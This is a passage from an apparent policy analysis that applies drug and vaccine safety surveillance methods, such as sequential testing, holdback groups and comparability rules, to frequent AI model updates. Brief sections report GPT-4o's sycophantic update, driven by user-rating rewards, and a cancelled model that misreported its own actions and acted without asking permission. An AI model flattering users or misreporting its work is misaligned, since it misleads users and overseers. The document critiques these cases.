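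Biological medicines need similar tracing because batches differ and because close copies of a product may share the name of its active ingredient. Since 2012, EU law has required member states to ensure, where appropriate, that reports on these medicines give the brand name and batch number. *Traceability of biopharmaceuticals in spontaneous reporting systems* (Vermeer et al., 2013) examined how often American and European reports gave these details from 2004 to 2010, before that rule applied. In drug classes where close copies were on sale in Europe, about 96% of reports identified the product. Only about a quarter of American reports on biological medicines and a fifth of European ones included a batch number, compared with under a tenth of reports on ordinary drugs in either region.

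Doctors and patients use a medicine's brand name, but the batch number is on packaging that has probably been thrown away. A model snapshot name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is more like the batch number, and most chatbot users never see one. Software has an advantage over medicines, because a "report a problem" button inside the conversation could attach the identifier automatically.

If reporters have to supply the version themselves, and do so as often as they supplied batch numbers in American reports, three-quarters of the reports will be useless for telling versions apart. In the earlier example of a six-week version with 100 million users, where 1% of events led to a report, the analyst expected about 12 reports and could detect a relative risk of 1.8. If only a quarter of those reports name the version, the analyst can expect about 3 usable ones, and the smallest detectable relative risk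 rises to about 2.8.

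## Detecting harm within one version's lifetime

Based on the half-life Cawley reported, half of a version's use may be over after six weeks. An analyst who waits for a complete count will mostly learn about people who have already stopped using the version. To protect those still using it, the analyst has to test the count repeatedly as it grows, and needs a fair comparison from the start.

### Testing every week

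In the earlier example, a six-week version with 100 million users and a 1% reporting rate had about 12 expected reports, or two a week. If the version is harmless, an analyst who tests once, after six weeks, and raises the alarm at 19 or more reports has a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst instead tests the running total every week, each time using a threshold that a harmless version has at most a 5% chance of reaching, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 9%. Each further week of testing would increase it.

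Vaccine researchers usually deal with this through the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out. At each look the analyst compares two explanations: either the product has no effect, or it multiplies the risk by r. If μ events were expected and c occurred, the Poisson formula makes that count

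e^((1−r)μ) × r^c

times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. An older form of the test made the analyst choose r in advance, and the result depended heavily on the choice. MaxSPRT uses the r that fits the data best, which is c/μ. Substituting that and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

If c is below μ, the LLR is zero. The analyst raises the alarm when the LLR reaches a critical value fixed before surveillance begins. Kulldorff and Silva calculated critical values that keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% even if the analyst checks the data after every event. The critical value is 3.125 for a maximum of 12 expected events and no alarm before the third report.

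Here is an invented run for a version that roughly doubles the risk:

| Week | Expected so far | Reports so far | LLR | Reports needed, single 5% test | Reports needed, MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 2.3 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 17 | 3.8 | 14 | 17 |

The alarm comes in week 4, with two weeks of the version's life left. Repeating the ordinary test would have raised it in week 3, so the protection against false alarms delayed it by a week.

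It also somewhat reduces the ability to detect harm. The next table assumes five weeks of surveillance at two expected reports a week. The sequential figures come from Kulldorff and Silva, and the delays are averages over the runs that produced a signal.

| True relative risk | Chance of a signal, one test at the end | Chance of a signal, MaxSPRT | Average delay, MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 32% | 2 weeks |
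| 2 | 84% | 73% | 2 weeks |
| 3 | over 99% | 99% | just over 1 week |
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 4 to 5 days |

Forbidding an alarm on the first one or two events speeds up detection of moderate risks. With a limit of 20 expected events and a doubled risk, requiring at least three events raises the chance of a signal from 92% to 94% and shortens the average wait by about 5%. Ruling out these early alarms uses up less of the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm, so the analyst can set a lower threshold for the rest of the surveillance.

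These calculations assume that the expected count is known and that past data are final. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the second the "anchoring assumption", and late reports violate it. If many reports about a chatbot arrive months after the event, the analyst has to lower the expected count for recent weeks to account for the delay, or a dangerous version will look safe while people are using it.

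### A vaccine that changes every year

Influenza vaccines are the closest medical precedent. Health authorities often change the vaccine's virus strains between seasons to match the viruses they expect to circulate. Last year's safety record may therefore not apply, and a season's vaccinations are over within months.

In the United States, the CDC and nine health care organisations run the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which holds the medical records of millions of their members. It uses rapid-cycle analysis, which tests new data every week for a short list of outcomes chosen in advance. *Near real-time surveillance for influenza vaccine safety* (2010) describes how researchers tested this method for influenza vaccines on data from three past seasons. Detecting harm this quickly requires recent records. According to Sentinel Initiative's *Rapid Surveillance Capability Protocol*, the settled data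 in FDA's Sentinel system are 9 to 12 months old on average, which is too old to stop a harm within a season.

*Post licensure surveillance of influenza vaccines in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, by Li, Stewart and colleagues, covers the 2013–14 and 2014–15 seasons. Each week, the researchers made two comparisons. The first compared observed events with the number expected from earlier seasons, adjusted for age and site. The second compared each person's events just after vaccination with their events in another period, which removes differences between people, such as underlying illness, that do not change over a few weeks.

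The system produced three signals in 2014–15, in a season with more than 3.4 million first doses of the standard vaccine:

| Date | Signal | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Bell's palsy, people 50 and over | 5 cases after 23,271 doses of a newer vaccine, relative risk 11.3 | 1 case confirmed; false signal |
| 3 December | Encephalitis | 17 cases against 7.8 expected | 1 case confirmed; false signal |
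| 10 December | Febrile seizures, children 6–23 months | 5 cases in the two days after vaccination, 1 in a seven-day comparison period | Real, mainly when doctors gave a pneumococcal vaccine at the same time |

The two periods differ in length, so the relative risk of seizures is (5/2) / (1/7) = 17.5. An end-of-season analysis estimated it at 5.3 for children who received both vaccines and 1.4 for those who didn't, though the 1.4 could be due to chance.

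Reading the medical charts showed that the two signals were false. One supposed new case of Bell's palsy was a coding error, and two others had begun before the vaccination. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 rapid-cycle studies, found that two-thirds of them reported no thorough follow-up of their signals. For an AI service, the equivalent of chart review is reading the conversations, which only the provider can do at scale.

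The comparison with earlier seasons missed the one real signal. Li and colleagues suggest that the baseline was too high because it included two seasons in which the vaccine was also associated with seizures. An AI company that compares each version with its predecessors will have the same problem if the predecessors cause the same harm.

Baselines also drift for reasons unrelated to the product. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that researchers building the system tested it on an older whooping-cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. The older vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because data collection had improved, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. Baselines for chatbots are likely to drift more, since both their users and what people ask of them change within months.

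### Fluvax, 2010

Western Australia had funded influenza vaccination for young children since 2008, and its 2010 programme used Fluvax, made by the Australian company CSL. WA Health's review, the *Stokes Report*, describes that year's vaccine as significantly different from earlier ones and notes that the limited trials beforehand had recorded more vomiting and diarrhoea than usual.

Children began having febrile convulsions (seizures brought on by fever) within 24 hours of influenza vaccination. An Australian state suspended its programme on 22 April 2010, and the next day national authorities advised against influenza vaccination for under-fives (Kelly, Carcione and colleagues, 2010, *Quantifying benefits and risks of vaccinating Australian children*). Australian influenza programmes normally begin in March, so officials acted within about seven weeks of the start, the same as the time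 between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Armstrong, Dowse and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological study of severe febrile reactions in young children in Western Australia*, counted 63 convulsions after at most 18,816 doses, or 3.3 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.2). Australia's regulator, the TGA, put the rate for Fluvax at 5 to 7 per 1,000 doses, compared with 0.1 to 1 per 1,000 in earlier data on influenza vaccines.

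Armstrong's doses would have been followed by about 19 convulsions at the top of that earlier range and about 2 at the bottom. Even against the higher baseline, the relative risk is above 3. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, detecting a relative risk of 3 takes about 2.5 expected events on average, or about 2,500 doses here. With complete records and weekly testing, analysts could probably have detected the increased risk after a fraction of the doses that children received.

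This speed was possible because the harm was common, came within a day, and alarmed parents enough to send them to a hospital. Nobody needed to understand the mechanism, and five months later TGA's *Investigation into febrile reactions in young children* (2010) still described the biological cause as unclear. TGA later reported that the manufacturer's research pointed to new virus strains combined with its standard production method. Australia has watched influenza vaccines more closely since. *Allergic adverse events following 2015 seasonal influenza vaccine, Victoria, Australia* reports that nurses in Victoria noticed a possible rise in allergic reactions in the second week of the 2015 programme.

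### Keeping some users on the old version

An AI provider can give a new version to a random share of users while the rest keep the old one, and return everyone to the old one if something goes wrong. Random assignment removes most of the baseline problem, because distressed, lonely and heavy users end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. Vaccine programmes lack both tools, since a doctor cannot take back a dose, and officials can hardly give a random half of the population last year's vaccine, which targets last year's viruses.

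Suppose a provider moves 1% of 100 million users to a new version, and each user has one conversation a day. If the old version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the test group should produce 100 such answers a day. The other 99 million users supply an almost exact baseline, so the earlier figures for expected events apply:

| Relative risk of the new version | Expected events needed | Time needed |
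|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 2 hours |
| 1.2 | 165 | 40 hours |
| 1.1 | 640 | 6 to 7 days |

Real tests would take longer, because one user's conversations resemble each other and people's behaviour varies by day of the week. A person or software must also recognise dangerous answers. But AI providers still have a large advantage over the vaccine programmes. After a full release, the provider can keep a small holdback group on the old version and continue the comparison.

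Comparing users of a new version with a holdback group kept on the old one measures only the difference between versions, so it would miss a harm that both cause equally often, such as encouraging delusions. Users also have to be assigned to versions at random. In June 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 for government vetting (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*). This kind of release limits early exposure, but customers who get early access are unlikely to resemble those who wait.

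### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already had most of these tools when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives this timeline:

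| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Return to the previous version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI put a partial fix in place three days after the release began and withdrew the update within about five. The responses to RotaShield and Fluvax came much more slowly. But the update had reached all users by the second day, and OpenAI had seen warnings before the release.

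Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and use with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to go by the test results rather than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

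The A/B test was well designed but used the wrong outcome measure. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The A/B test measured the model partly by the same ratings, so a more flattering model could be expected to score better. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion without correcting this bias.

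OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to expert testers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Without an announcement, outsiders have no date for comparing reports from before and after an update.

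### Reversals and a cancelled launch in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reversed three changes that had worsened the work of Claude Code, its programming tool. The changes endangered no one, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail how long the problems took to detect.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
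| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments running at the time also obscured the bug. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

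Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a fixed time before it reaches more users, for any change that might make the model less capable. To separate the effects of overlapping changes, it would also need to assign users to each change separately and at random, and record which changes each user received.

OpenAI has tried to do part of the comparison before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They count the bad answers to make a forecast, then check it against real use after launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 types of bad behaviour. The forecasts were typically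 off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

This method would probably catch a large rise in a common fault, but it cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Its error of 1.5 is also as large as many of the relative risks that surveillance tries to detect. Because it simulates only one answer at a time, it cannot show how a month of conversations affects a person.

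In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before acting. OpenAI had said in 2025 that deception could block a launch. For this kind of fault, cancelling a launch is better than any surveillance, because no customer is exposed.

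### Which harms show up in six weeks

The next table applies the same 1% test group to four kinds of harm over six weeks, a period covering 42 million conversations, or about 115,000 person-years. The frequencies are assumptions.

| Harm | Expected cases | Smallest detectable relative risk | What limits detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical answer, 1 in 10,000 conversations | 4,200 | 1.04 | Recognising the answer as dangerous |
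| Detailed help with a serious attack, 1 in 10 million conversations | 4 | about 2.5 | Too few cases |
| Hospital emergency, 1 per 10,000 person-years | 12 | about 1.8 | The provider has no hospital records |
| Loss of a skill after six months of use | 0 | None | Time |

The harms a provider can detect within one version's lifetime are frequent, acute and visible in the conversation itself, such as bad medical advice, insecure code, flattery and encouragement of a delusion. A provider can find a rise in these within hours or days of a release to randomly chosen users if it has decided beforehand to measure them. GPT-4o's sycophancy met the other conditions, but OpenAI had not decided beforehand to measure it.

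A larger test group makes rare harms easier to detect, but it also exposes more people before anyone knows whether the version is safe. Testers can instead search for rare failures deliberately, though this does not show how often they occur in ordinary use. To detect emergencies that happen offline, the provider could keep a list of who had which version and match it to hospital records, with users' consent. Six weeks of exposure could then be enough to detect harm, even if the records arrived after the version had been retired.

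Such matching is not enough to detect skill loss that takes six months to appear. Even a holdback group would have to stay on one version for all six months, and the version it is compared with would have to last as long.

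## When a change makes a new product under current rules

FDA screens a new drug weekly for three years, starting on the day of its approval. An AI service that changes every few weeks has no such starting date, and its surveillance period restarts only if the maker, a regulator or a law treats the changed product as new.

The decision about whether a change makes a new product determines whether analysts pool reports from before and after the change or count them separately. Pooling can dilute the signal of a new harm, while counting separately can leave too few reports to show anything.

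### Software changes in US medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. It also says that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged.

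When the maker changes the software, it has to decide for itself whether to go back to FDA. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. For high-risk devices, the maker has to go back to FDA for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes to a 510(k) device, the maker only has to update its own records.

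The test applies to the finished device, so a new system prompt or filter can make it a new product, just as new weights can, if the effect is large enough.

### Chains of similar devices

The older device in a 510(k) comparison is called the predicate. Once FDA clears the new device, another maker can use it as a predicate, and so on. Each device in the chain resembles the one before it, but the last may differ a good deal from the first.

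Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours, and FDA clears a series of successors that each find two fewer than the one before. The fifth successor finds 80. An analyst who compares it with the fourth sees missed tumours rise from 18 to 20 per 100, a relative risk of 1.11, which takes about 520 expected events to detect. Comparing it with the first program shows that missed tumours have doubled from 10 to 20 per 100, which takes about 8 expected events to detect.

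US law partly guards against this for devices with pre-approved update plans. If a predicate has changed under such a plan, the maker of a new device must compare that device with the predicate as it was before the changes. But once FDA clears the updated version in its own right, that version can serve as a predicate for later devices.

### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get FDA's agreement to future updates when it first applies to sell the device. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), typical changes are support for new equipment, retraining, and slight adjustments to the intended use.

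A maker can release an update without a new submission if the update is on the list and the maker follows the protocol. If the maker departs from the protocol, even a listed update will probably need a new submission. FDA can seize a device whose maker ignores the plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

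These tests can establish accuracy, but they would not reveal a rare harm. The device also keeps its original authorisation, so an analyst gets no signal from the process to start a new count. FDA recommends that the label describe updates as the maker releases them, for example in a version history, which would at least let the analyst see where to split the existing count.

Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of those 43, the makers publicly reported all the elements the researchers looked for, including how they would notify users. Most notification plans relied on changes to the label or instructions,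 and 18% used release notes.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). The first study's total averages about 265 devices a year, so the two studies probably counted different sets of devices.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Alternatively, many makers may not intend to update their models. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. It also points out that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event.

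### FDA's questions about generative AI

By June 2026 FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August it published a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains no policy proposals. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists changes to models, prompts, retrieval and guardrails as ways a device may evolve. The possible responses range from the maker recording the change to FDA authorising it beforehand.

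FDA also asks how a device maker can find out that another company has updated the model its product runs on. A maker cannot judge the significance of a change it doesn't know about. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The border-input test could be one such control.

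The paper also suggests accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will do this readily, because the agency has suggested similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She also notes that US quality rules require makers to repeat their checks when they change the design, but that a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change.

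Even simpler AI can start to behave differently when the equipment around it changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI system for breast cancer screening that suddenly recalled three times as many women for further tests after the X-ray machine received a software update, although the AI itself had not changed.

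### A British rehearsal

The UK has no formal AI-specific definition of a "significant change" to a medical device, and its law does not yet provide for change control plans. On 11 February 2026, its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tried out both ideas with people from industry, the health service and universities as part of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy.

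The delegates worked through a draft flowchart for determining whether a change alters the device's intended purpose, then what it alters in the product or model, then what its impact would be. They agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant. They also thought a plan should exclude any change the maker cannot monitor adequately.

One of the three test products, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a language model to summarise patient notes for clinicians. Delegates thought a plan could probably cover small prompt refinements if the maker documented them and kept performance within set limits. They thought switching to another version of the underlying model was riskier and, in most cases, outside what a plan should allow.

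That ranking is reasonable on average, but a prompt edit can do a lot of damage. Faulty system prompts caused three incidents with Grok in 2025, and one added instruction measurably worsened Claude Code. The delegates themselves said that the size of a technical change does not determine how significant it is.

They agreed strongly that regulators need to consider small changes together, because a series of updates can add up to a different product even if no single one is significant. They did not settle when that happens. As with the tumour programs, comparing each update with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully assessed version would make the accumulated change much easier to see.

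Workshop delegates also said that clinicians who get used to the summaries may check them less carefully, which would make the software riskier without changing its version number. They suggested watching for shorter review times, but warned that these can have other causes.

### General AI models in Europe and California

The EU AI Act has separate tests for systems and models. For a high-risk AI system, such as one that triages emergency patients, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the product meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that such a change requires a new assessment, while changes the provider defined in advance do not. The Act does not specify how detailed the advance definition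 must be.

Providers of high-risk systems must also run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the test for these models is computing power. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A short round of fine-tuning can change how a model answers a suicidal user while using far less than that,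 and a new system prompt uses no training compute. Abraham and Bucknall likewise read the threshold as applying mainly to fine-tuning and missing many changes to the deployed system.

The threshold is meant for outsiders who modify a model. The guidelines treat the original provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would not have created a new model.

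California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. Analysts therefore get a dated public document only for the versions that the developer considers new or substantially modified.

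| Rule | Who decides that a change is significant | New weights | New prompt, filter or router |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The maker first; FDA can disagree | Covered | Covered if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| UK medical devices | No AI-specific test yet | Covered | Covered in principle |
| EU high-risk systems | The provider first, under the Act's definition | Covered | Covered if compliance or purpose changes |
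| EU general-purpose models | A compute threshold, for outside modifiers | Covered above the threshold | Not covered |
| California frontier models | The developer, by its own published criteria | Covered if "substantially modified" | Not stated, and probably not covered |

The rules that cover the whole system apply to medical devices and high-risk uses. Consumer chatbots, which have far more users, mostly fall under the last two rows of the table. Neither rule in those rows would have restarted a count when OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time or began sending distressed users to another model.

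### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when an update moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly changes which requests the model refuses in a fixed set of safety tests, or adds a dangerous ability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model. A drift trigger applies when a model keeps its name but its answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit. The provider must then update the documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a system prompt, safety classifier, router, retrieval system, tool, thinking budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

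Here is how the triggers might have worked in four cases:

| Case | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | Only if the tests covered flattery | Probably | No, the weights changed |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests, August 2025 | No | Unlikely at 0.8% of requests | Not until Anthropic found the fault |
| GPT-5.2's shorter thinking time, January 2026 | Only if scores moved far enough | Possibly | Yes |
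| Claude Code's instruction to write less, April 2026 | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |

The component trigger is the most useful of the three for surveillance, because analysts would get the date of a change whether or not anyone thought it mattered. But the log could be very long, and analysts could not start a new count for every entry. Instead, when reports rose, they would need to look up what had changed shortly before.

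Outsiders also need permission to check what providers disclose, because most providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics.

### Oversight in proportion to the update

Fully reassessing every update would be impractical, and most proposals sort updates by importance. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, bases its case on 143 changelogs from five AI companies between October 2023 and January 2025. It classed 61.1% of updates as potentially raising systemic risk, through new features, stronger capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% were mainly about safety and security.

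The article recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and a simplified one or none for minor improvements. Safety updates should be encouraged. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a comparable shortcut for models at least as safe as one already assessed. Under the article's approach, each company would have needed about one comprehensive assessment a month for those 143 updates, a real but not absurd burden.

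The weak point is how changes are sorted into categories. The article opens with the harm that GPT-4o's flattering update could do, but that update would probably have landed in the light category because it added no feature or platform and OpenAI expected it to be subtle. A changelog also lists only what a company chose to announce. The article acknowledges part of the problem, warning that significant capability jumps could be missed if nobody defines and measures the categories properly.

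### Gaming the thresholds and delaying the fixes

Providers may try to game any published threshold. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the reference tests while the model's behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, and expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. A provider could also split a large update into several small ones that each stay under the threshold. Measuring change from the last fully evaluated version would prevent this, but that version would have to remain available for comparison.

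Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to object to higher compliance costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to make changes. Their numbers are only illustrations, and companies would presumably contest every one.

The more serious objection is that heavy regulatory duties could delay safety fixes. MHRA's report says that even limited changes may trigger reassessment under current rules, which could slow improvements or make it harder even to maintain performance. A surgeons' society also warns, in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, of regulatory bottlenecks where manufacturers lack well-designed change plans.

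Delaying a chatbot fix could affect a great many people. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattering update, a change to the system prompt, took three days. If OpenAI had needed to wait a week for approval, its users would have kept using the faulty version in the meantime. But the component trigger requires disclosure rather than permission, so it would not have delayed that fix. The objection about delay applies mainly to rules that require approval in advance.

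Exempting anything a provider calls a safety fix would be too broad, since a filter meant to block talk of self-harm can also block somebody asking for a crisis line. A rule could let the provider make the change at once, report it within days and evaluate it afterwards.

Returning to an earlier version is the easiest case. The old version has already been assessed, and analysts can resume its count where it stopped, provided the prompts, filters and router are also restored. The MHRA delegates wanted change plans to state when a maker would return to an earlier version, and wanted any safety-related return to feed into surveillance.

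## Showing that old evidence still applies after a change

When a provider moves to a new version instead of returning to an old one, analysts can continue the old count only if someone shows that the old evidence still applies. Makers of biological medicines have had to do this since the 1990s.

### Medicines made by living cells

Most modern biological medicines are large proteins that living cells produce, fold into shape and attach sugars to. A new growth medium or purification step can alter the folding, the sugars or the traces of impurity in the product. Any of these changes can affect how well the medicine works or whether the patient's immune system attacks it. *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics* explains that makers still change their processes to improve stability, produce more or comply with new rules.

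Running a full clinical trial after every change would be slow and expensive. In 1996 FDA introduced comparability, which lets a maker rely on its earlier trials if it can show that the product is still essentially the same. Regulators and drug companies agreed on an international guideline for showing this, ICH Q5E, which the European Medicines Agency published as *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005).

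Under Q5E, the old and new products must be "highly similar" but need not be identical. Existing knowledge must also be good enough to predict that any remaining differences will not affect safety or efficacy.

The maker first works out what the change could affect and which measurable properties, or quality attributes, matter for safety, including the protein's structure, biological activity and impurities. It sets the criteria for "highly similar" and compares batches from before and after the change. The routine tests a batch must pass before sale are generally not enough, because they are meant to confirm ordinary quality. Q5E recommends choosing the tests most likely to reveal a difference and, where appropriate, measuring the same property by methods based on different physical principles. Storing both products under stress can also reveal differences that are invisible when they are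 fresh.

The comparison can end in five ways:

| Laboratory result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, and the tests could detect the differences that matter | The products are comparable |
| Highly similar, but the tests could miss a difference that matters | More tests, or studies in animals or people |
| Some differences, which experience indicates are harmless | The products are comparable |
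| Some differences, which might be harmful | Studies in animals or people |
| Large differences | The products are not comparable |

The maker of CMAB007, a Chinese copy of the antibody omalizumab, went through these steps after changing the growth medium and a purification method to increase output fivefold. *A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* describes how the maker ranked the product's attributes by risk, set criteria for each rank, and compared the new product with both the old one and the original brand, Xolair. All the attributes met the criteria. The maker then gave 114 healthy men a single dose of either the new product or Xolair. It used Xolair rather than its own earlier product as the comparison to guard against "biological drift", in which a series of small changes adds up to a large one.

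The study in men mainly tested how the body handles the drug. Even if all 114 had taken the new product and none had been harmed, the risk could still have been as high as 1 in 38 by the rule of three. The maker was relying on the laboratory results to assess rare harms.

### Eprex

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Many people with chronic kidney disease take it for anaemia. It originally contained human serum albumin, a blood protein, as a stabiliser. In 1998 its maker, part of Johnson & Johnson, replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent, in most countries outside the United States. It did this to remove a hypothetical risk of infection from human blood products.

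Soon afterwards more patients began to develop pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells. Their immune systems had made antibodies against the drug, and these also neutralised their own erythropoietin. Doctors had linked only three such cases to this type of drug in the decade after its introduction in 1989. By June 2004 Johnson & Johnson had received reports of 206 cases that it attributed to Eprex, all in people with kidney disease. No cancer patient taking the drug had developed the condition.

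The company investigated the manufacturing process and the contents of the prefilled syringes, and at first found nothing that could explain the cases. Then a chromatography test, which separates a mixture and shows each component as a peak, produced a series of small extra peaks. The peaks came from organic compounds that polysorbate 80 had drawn out of the syringes' rubber stoppers. In mice, these compounds strengthened the immune response to an injected protein.

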